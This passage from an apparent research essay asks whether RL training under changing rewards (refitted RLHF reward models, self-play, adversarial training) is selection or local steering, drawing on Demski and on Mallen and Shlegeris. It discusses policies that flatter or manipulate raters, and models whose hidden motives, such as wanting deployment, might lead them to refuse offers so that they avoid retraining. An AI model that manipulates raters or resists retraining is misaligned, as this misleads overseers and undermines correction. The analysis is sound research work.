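Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. They also show that longer episodes can create an incentive for influence. Suppose there are two reward functions and the change from the first to the second is permanent. If the learner can earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than without it, then maximising Bob's judgement at each step favours influence once episodes are long enough.

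Short horizons do not solve the problem either. Clickbait gets clicks now but reduces trust later, so a system that ignores the future will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may not. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF for language models to the second row of the table, because people judge an answer after reading it. An answer that flatters or misleads its rater changes the rater's judgement before they score it. The frozen-reward gradient fully reinforces this kind of influence because the influence happens within the episode.

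### Leaving the effect out as a safeguard

The frozen-reward gradient does offer some protection, because it gives a policy no direct credit for making the next round's raters or reward model easier to please. Aiming for the performative optimum, as Chen and Huang do, restores that credit. When the return comes from people the policy can influence, the performative optimum may be a policy that manipulates them, so the stable policy may be preferable.

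But a stable policy is not necessarily a good one. In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners settle at −2 each when −1 each was available, even though nothing is wrong with the reward. Whether to include a learner's effect on its own reward in its objective therefore depends on what the reward state is. If it is an opponent's behaviour, it is part of the task, and shaping it can benefit both sides. If it is a rater's judgement, it is the measure of success, and a policy that gains by changing it makes that measure less reliable.

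Leaving the effect out also does not stop a policy from changing people. Krueger and colleagues point out that a policy with no incentive to change preferences does not necessarily have an incentive to preserve them. Their recommender also shifted users' interests under ordinary training, only more slowly. Carroll and colleagues define influence without reference to the policy's own reward: a policy influences people if their reward functions develop differently than they would have had the system done nothing.

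## Whether training on a changing reward is selection among models or local steering

An update that ignores the policy's effect on its later rewards responds only to the current reward. Yet people often describe a whole training run as selection, as if it had searched through the possible models and kept one with a high score. A fixed reward at least defines such a score, but a changing reward may not.

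### Selection and control

*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) divides processes that reliably reach some outcome into selection and control. Selection tries out candidates and keeps good ones. Demski's main example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly proposes a solution and gets feedback on it, then outputs a single choice. The algorithm can try any candidate, a candidate's score does not depend on earlier attempts, and only the final output matters.

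A controller has only one attempt at its task, and each action affects both the result and the options that remain. A heat-seeking missile, for example, uses its sensors to correct its course in flight, but it can't go back and try a different path. A thermostat is a simpler controller that corrects the temperature when its sensor shows that the room is too hot or too cold.

A steering process can contain a selection process. A chess program makes each real move only once, so from the outside it is steering, but it chooses each move by searching through many possible ones.

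Demski doesn't formally define the distinction, and he discusses cases that don't fit it neatly. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with fixed odds. Earlier choices don't affect the machines, as in selection, but the gambler keeps the winnings and losses from every pull, as in control. This suggests that only the end result counts in selection, while every outcome counts in control. Natural selection is a counterexample, because it has no end result but Demski considers it obviously selection. He also considers whether the two terms describe ways of analysing a process rather than kinds of process.

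He had described control as what remains when evaluating candidates becomes impractical. One reader disagreed, arguing that search is the fallback, because someone who knows how a heater works has nothing to search for. Another doubted that you can tell much about a system's behaviour from its internal structure, since a system built for selection can imitate one built for control, and vice versa.

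Demski's remarks suggest different answers about whether training on a changing reward is selection or control. He classes stochastic gradient descent as selection, even though its feedback is imperfect, but he calls changing conditions a control issue. He also sets aside objectives that depend on the search's own choices, as a history-dependent reward does, calling them not very interesting for his purposes.

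### The argument for local steering

In *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019), Demski writes that offline learning has a function to optimise and online learning does not. He connects this to the earlier distinction, saying that selection has access to an evaluation function and control does not. One can extend this to changing rewards with an argument that he does not make himself:

1. A training run selects models by expected return only if one score applies to all candidate parameters throughout the run.
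2. Under a history-dependent reward, the same parameters can earn different returns at different times, so expected return is not such a score.
3. A run with a history-dependent reward therefore does not select models by expected return.
4. Each update depends only on the present parameters, the present reward state and whatever the optimiser has stored.
5. Such a run is therefore a series of local responses to the present reward, which is steering and not selection.

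The claim about history-dependent rewards applies to RLHF with a refitted reward model, self-play against past versions, and training with an attacker that lags behind the defender. It does not apply to self-play against an exact copy, but in a symmetric zero-sum game every policy has the same expected return against its own copy, so expected return gives no basis for selecting among policies there either.

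Selection doesn't always need one score throughout the run. Demski describes a counterexample, a learning method by Jürgen Schmidhuber. The learner changes its own strategy, later compares its average reward since the change with its lifetime average, and undoes the change if the recent average is lower. Demski notes that this learner can no longer learn if the environment subtracts a steadily growing amount from every reward.

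In the two-answer example, suppose both scores fall by 0.01 per step. A policy with p = 0.5 averages about 0.4 over the first 20 steps. If the learner then moves to p = 0.6, it averages about 0.3 over the next 20. A learner that compares these averages would return to p = 0.5 and undo an improvement. A trainer who ran both policies at the same time would see that p = 0.6 earns 0.1 more. Policy-gradient training would also still move in the right direction, since both scores fall equally.

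Selection therefore requires the candidates' order to stay the same, but their scores can change as long as the trainer compares them under the same reward state. The argument against selection is sound only when the changing reward also changes that order.

### A ranking that lasts for a moment

One objection is that a ranking of policies always exists, because F(θ, ψ) gives every possible policy a score if the reward state ψ is frozen at its current value.

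This ranking works for stretches of training in which the reward state stays fixed. In RLHF, that is the time between refits of the reward model, which can be thousands of policy steps or only two. In self-play, it is the time until a new version joins the pool of opponents. In adversarial training, it is the defender's turn under an alternating schedule such as MAGIC's. If both networks update together, the ranking lasts for a single update.

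A single ranking of policies can describe a whole run only if the rankings from different moments agree. They agree in a game of pure skill, because a more skilful policy does better against every opponent. With the straight-line reward model, the line fitted at μ = 0 gives higher scores to policies with larger μ, but continuous refitting leads to μ = 2, so a prediction based only on the first ranking would be wrong.

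### A fixed rule for the whole system

History dependence also disappears if the system's state is defined to include the policy, the reward state, the stored data and the optimiser's memory. The next state then depends only on the current one and chance, through a rule that never changes. This is true in all three setups, provided that nothing outside the system changes the reward, as would happen if the news shifted raters' tastes.

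But following a fixed update rule doesn't have to increase any objective. For example, the two players with losses xy and −xy follow a fixed rule, but if their steps are small enough, they circle the equilibrium instead of approaching it.

Expected return gives every pair (θ, ψ) a score, but training does not maximize that score over both θ and ψ. An attacker changes ψ to lower the defender's return, and fitting a reward model changes ψ to predict raters' choices. In the example of an answer that loses value as it becomes common, training moves past the policy with the highest return to one with a lower return.

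The objection shows that a run with a changing reward can still follow a rule and be predictable. A claim about selection also requires a function that the rule tends to increase. Such functions exist in special cases. In potential games, all the players increase one shared function, and continuously refitting the straight line makes the policy increase the average true reward.

### A fixed target behind the changing reward

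That last case suggests a stronger objection, that the reward state may change only because it is a series of estimates of something fixed. Demski does not treat noisy feedback as a reason to exclude gradient descent from selection, so noise in the reward model need not exclude RLHF.

In RLHF, the natural target is the raters' actual preferences. If those preferences stay the same, they can be used to rank policies. For training to follow that ranking, the reward model must also correctly predict, at least on average, which changes would improve the policy. This requires enough comparisons and a policy that keeps producing the answers that need comparing.

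In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the fixed gold reward could rank all the results, but it didn't determine which of them a run would reach.

In adversarial training, developers can rank models by robust value once they have fixed the class of attackers and the judge. Training reliably raises robust value only if the attacker's objective is the exact opposite of the defender's and the attacker's strategy, not just its success rate, stays close to that of a best response.

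In self-play, a skill score is a suitable target if the game has one. Exploitability is defined for every symmetric zero-sum game, but self-play does not always reduce it, as the disc game shows.

The target also has to be independent of the result. If a policy's score were defined as its closeness to the run's final parameters, every run would end with the highest possible score. Every process would then count as selection, so calling one a selection process would not distinguish it from any other.

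### Selection by comparison

A tournament selects a winner without giving any candidate an absolute score. Selection in general therefore does not require such scores, although selection by expected return may.

What a tournament selects for depends on the game. In a game of pure skill, the strongest player would win a knockout tournament from any place in the draw. But suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and two of them play a first match while the third goes straight to the final. If A and B play first, A wins and then loses to C. In the other two possible draws, the player who skips the first match also wins, so the tournament selects for a lucky place in the draw.

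This objection fits self-play best, because there the policies can play each other. It holds if developers run such matches and keep the winners. Doing so produces a strong policy if the results depend more on overall skill than on cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Ordinary self-play with one learner doesn't select winners, because each new version replaces the previous one whether or not it would win a match between them.

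Population-based training selects among models by replacing weak learners with copies of strong ones. It could also select among RLHF policies or defenders, as long as all the candidates face the same raters or attackers at the same time.

In all three setups, comparisons between answers are much more common than comparisons between models. A labeller chooses the better of two answers, GRPO compares the answers in a group, and rejection sampling discards the wrong ones. This can reasonably be called selection, but the candidates are outputs of a single policy, and the update changes that policy without comparing it with other policies.

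### Choosing among checkpoints

Developers do compare models when they decide which checkpoint to release. If they test every checkpoint on the same evaluation and keep the best, they are selecting by a fixed score, however much the training reward changed. This objection applies equally in RLHF, self-play and adversarial training.

The evaluation has to stay independent of the training runs it judges. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, describe how developers test models on signals kept out of training, decide whether to deploy the models, and adjust the training if the results are bad. They warn that developers who repeat this often enough may end up training on close correlates of their tests. The evaluation then has its own reward state, which depends on the project's history.

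Chance can also determine which checkpoint is chosen. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of one point, the best score will be about 1.9 points above the average. Evaluating the chosen checkpoint again on new questions would reveal this.

Even a perfect evaluation explains only why one checkpoint was chosen over the other candidates. If all 20 candidates flatter their users, choosing the best one does not explain the flattery. That choice narrows the options only to the top 5% of those 20. Almost any random setting of a language model's weights would produce nonsense, so most of the narrowing happened in the training that produced the checkpoints, and whether that training was selection remains an open question.

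### A fixed reward does not make gradient ascent selection

Even when the reward is fixed, policy-gradient training follows one path without testing the policies on other paths. Sigaud (2022), in *Combining Evolution and Deep Reinforcement Learning for Policy Search*, points out that the estimated gradient can be quite wrong because it comes from a limited sample, yet the algorithm applies it "blindly", without checking that the new policy is better. Evolutionary methods, by contrast, evaluate every policy they generate and remove the poor ones.

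Selection and local steering can give different results when an objective has several peaks. If one peak has a return of 0.6 and another a return of 1, gradient ascent that starts near the lower peak will normally end there. A process that tried one policy near each peak would keep the better one. A claim that training selected the best model is therefore doubtful even under a fixed reward, because training may never have reached the best model.

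Many of the 45 algorithms in Sigaud's survey add a real selection step to gradient training. In ERL, a policy trained by gradient steps periodically joins a population of evolving policies and survives only if it performs well enough. CEM-RL applies gradient steps to half of its population, keeps the policies that benefit and discards the others. Each policy in these systems acts in its own copy of the environment, so its performance does not depend on its competitors.

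Evaluating every policy takes a lot of experience, so some algorithms use a value network to estimate performance instead. As this network learns, its ranking of the same policies can change. These algorithms still generate candidates, compare them and reject some, so selection can take place under a changing score.

People disagree about whether plain gradient descent counts as selection. *Optimisation* (2026), an essay that distinguishes selective from predictive processes, lists gradient descent on Atari games as selective. One commenter objected that gradient descent has no pool of candidates, no rejection and no competition. Another replied that it can be seen as selecting among all the possible small steps from the current position.

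Random variation followed by selection can produce the same average movement as gradient ascent. For a policy with one parameter θ and a fixed objective J, the returns of two neighbours, θ + s and θ − s, differ by about 2sJ′(θ). If the process chooses θ + s with probability ½ + k times this difference, where k is a small constant, and otherwise chooses θ − s, the average move is about 4ks²J′(θ), which is proportional to the gradient. Gradient ascent calculates the direction without creating the neighbours.

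The same calculation works if the reward changes between steps, because both neighbours are compared under the same reward state. The average move then follows the gradient of the reward held fixed at its current state. So whether gradient ascent counts as selection among small steps does not depend on whether the reward is fixed or history-dependent.

The argument for local steering is correct that the updates are local, but the changing reward is not the cause. Policy-gradient training makes local updates even when the reward is frozen. A changing reward matters for the narrower claim that the run as a whole selected a policy with a high expected return from the range of possible policies. That claim requires a stable ranking of policies by expected return, as well as evidence that the process compared alternatives or would have reached the same policy from other starting points.

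### What "training selected for X" can still mean

Mallen and Shlegeris apply the phrase to cognitive patterns rather than whole models. Cognitive patterns are computations inside a model that affect its actions. A pattern's influence is how differently the model would act without it, and training selects the pattern if that influence grows. As an illustration, they suggest measuring influence as the KL divergence between the model's action probabilities with the pattern removed and with it in place.

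Suppose removing a pattern always returns the probability of a flattering answer to 0.5. If the intact model flatters with probability 0.6, the pattern's influence is about 0.02. If training raises that probability to 0.9, the pattern's influence rises to about 0.51. Researchers could measure this growth under a fixed or changing reward without scoring the whole model.

Predicting which patterns will gain influence is harder. Mallen and Shlegeris do this with a diagram of how actions in a training episode lead to reward and then to influence after training. They acknowledge that the diagram will not help much if each change depends heavily on the patterns already present, because a single episode then can't represent the whole run. In their example, early penalties teach a model to avoid one form of cheating, so it never discovers a subtler version that would earn more reward. Refitting the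 reward model adds to the problem, because the link from actions to reward can also differ between rounds.

For claims about whole policies, the wording has to name the reward state, or a fixed measure that can replace it:

| Setup | Claim that needs rewording | Clearer claim |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward | "Training selected the highest-scoring model." | "Training raised this policy's score under the reward model." |
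| RLHF with refitting | "Training selected for high reward." | "In each round, training favoured answers that the current reward model scored highly." |
| Self-play against a copy | "Training selected for winning." | "Each update favoured moves that did well against the current policy. The final policy beats the starting one in 80% of games." |
| Self-play against past versions | "Training selected the strongest policy." | "Training favoured policies that did well against the versions saved so far." |
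| Adversarial training | "Training selected for robustness." | "Training favoured resistance to the attacks the defender met. New attackers succeed 20% of the time." |

The percentages are invented to show the form. The sentence "Developers selected this checkpoint for its score on a fixed test" is accurate as written in all of these setups, if the developers compared several checkpoints and chose this one for its score.

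Stronger claims are reasonable when their assumptions hold. "Self-play selected for skill" is reasonable shorthand in a game of pure skill, because every update tends to raise the same score. "RLHF selected for what raters prefer" is reasonable if the raters' preferences stayed fixed and an independent measure of those preferences shows that the policy improved. "Adversarial training selected for robustness" requires evidence that robust value rose, which means freezing the defender and testing it against attackers trained to break it.

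Claims about motives need more evidence than these rankings provide, because two models that always behave the same way in training earn the same expected return under every reward state, even if one wants reward and the other wants to be deployed. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), a follow-up to Mallen and Shlegeris's essay, stresses that such models can behave very differently after training. It also says that the original behavioral selection model left out how an AI's own reflection might change its motives.

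We should therefore say that training favoured behaviour that earned reward, rather than that it selected for models that want reward, and treat the model's motive as a separate hypothesis. Mallen and Shlegeris describe one test of that motive, in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful or unproductive. A model that wants reward should accept, while one that wants to keep its influence after training should refuse, because accepting could lead developers to retrain it.
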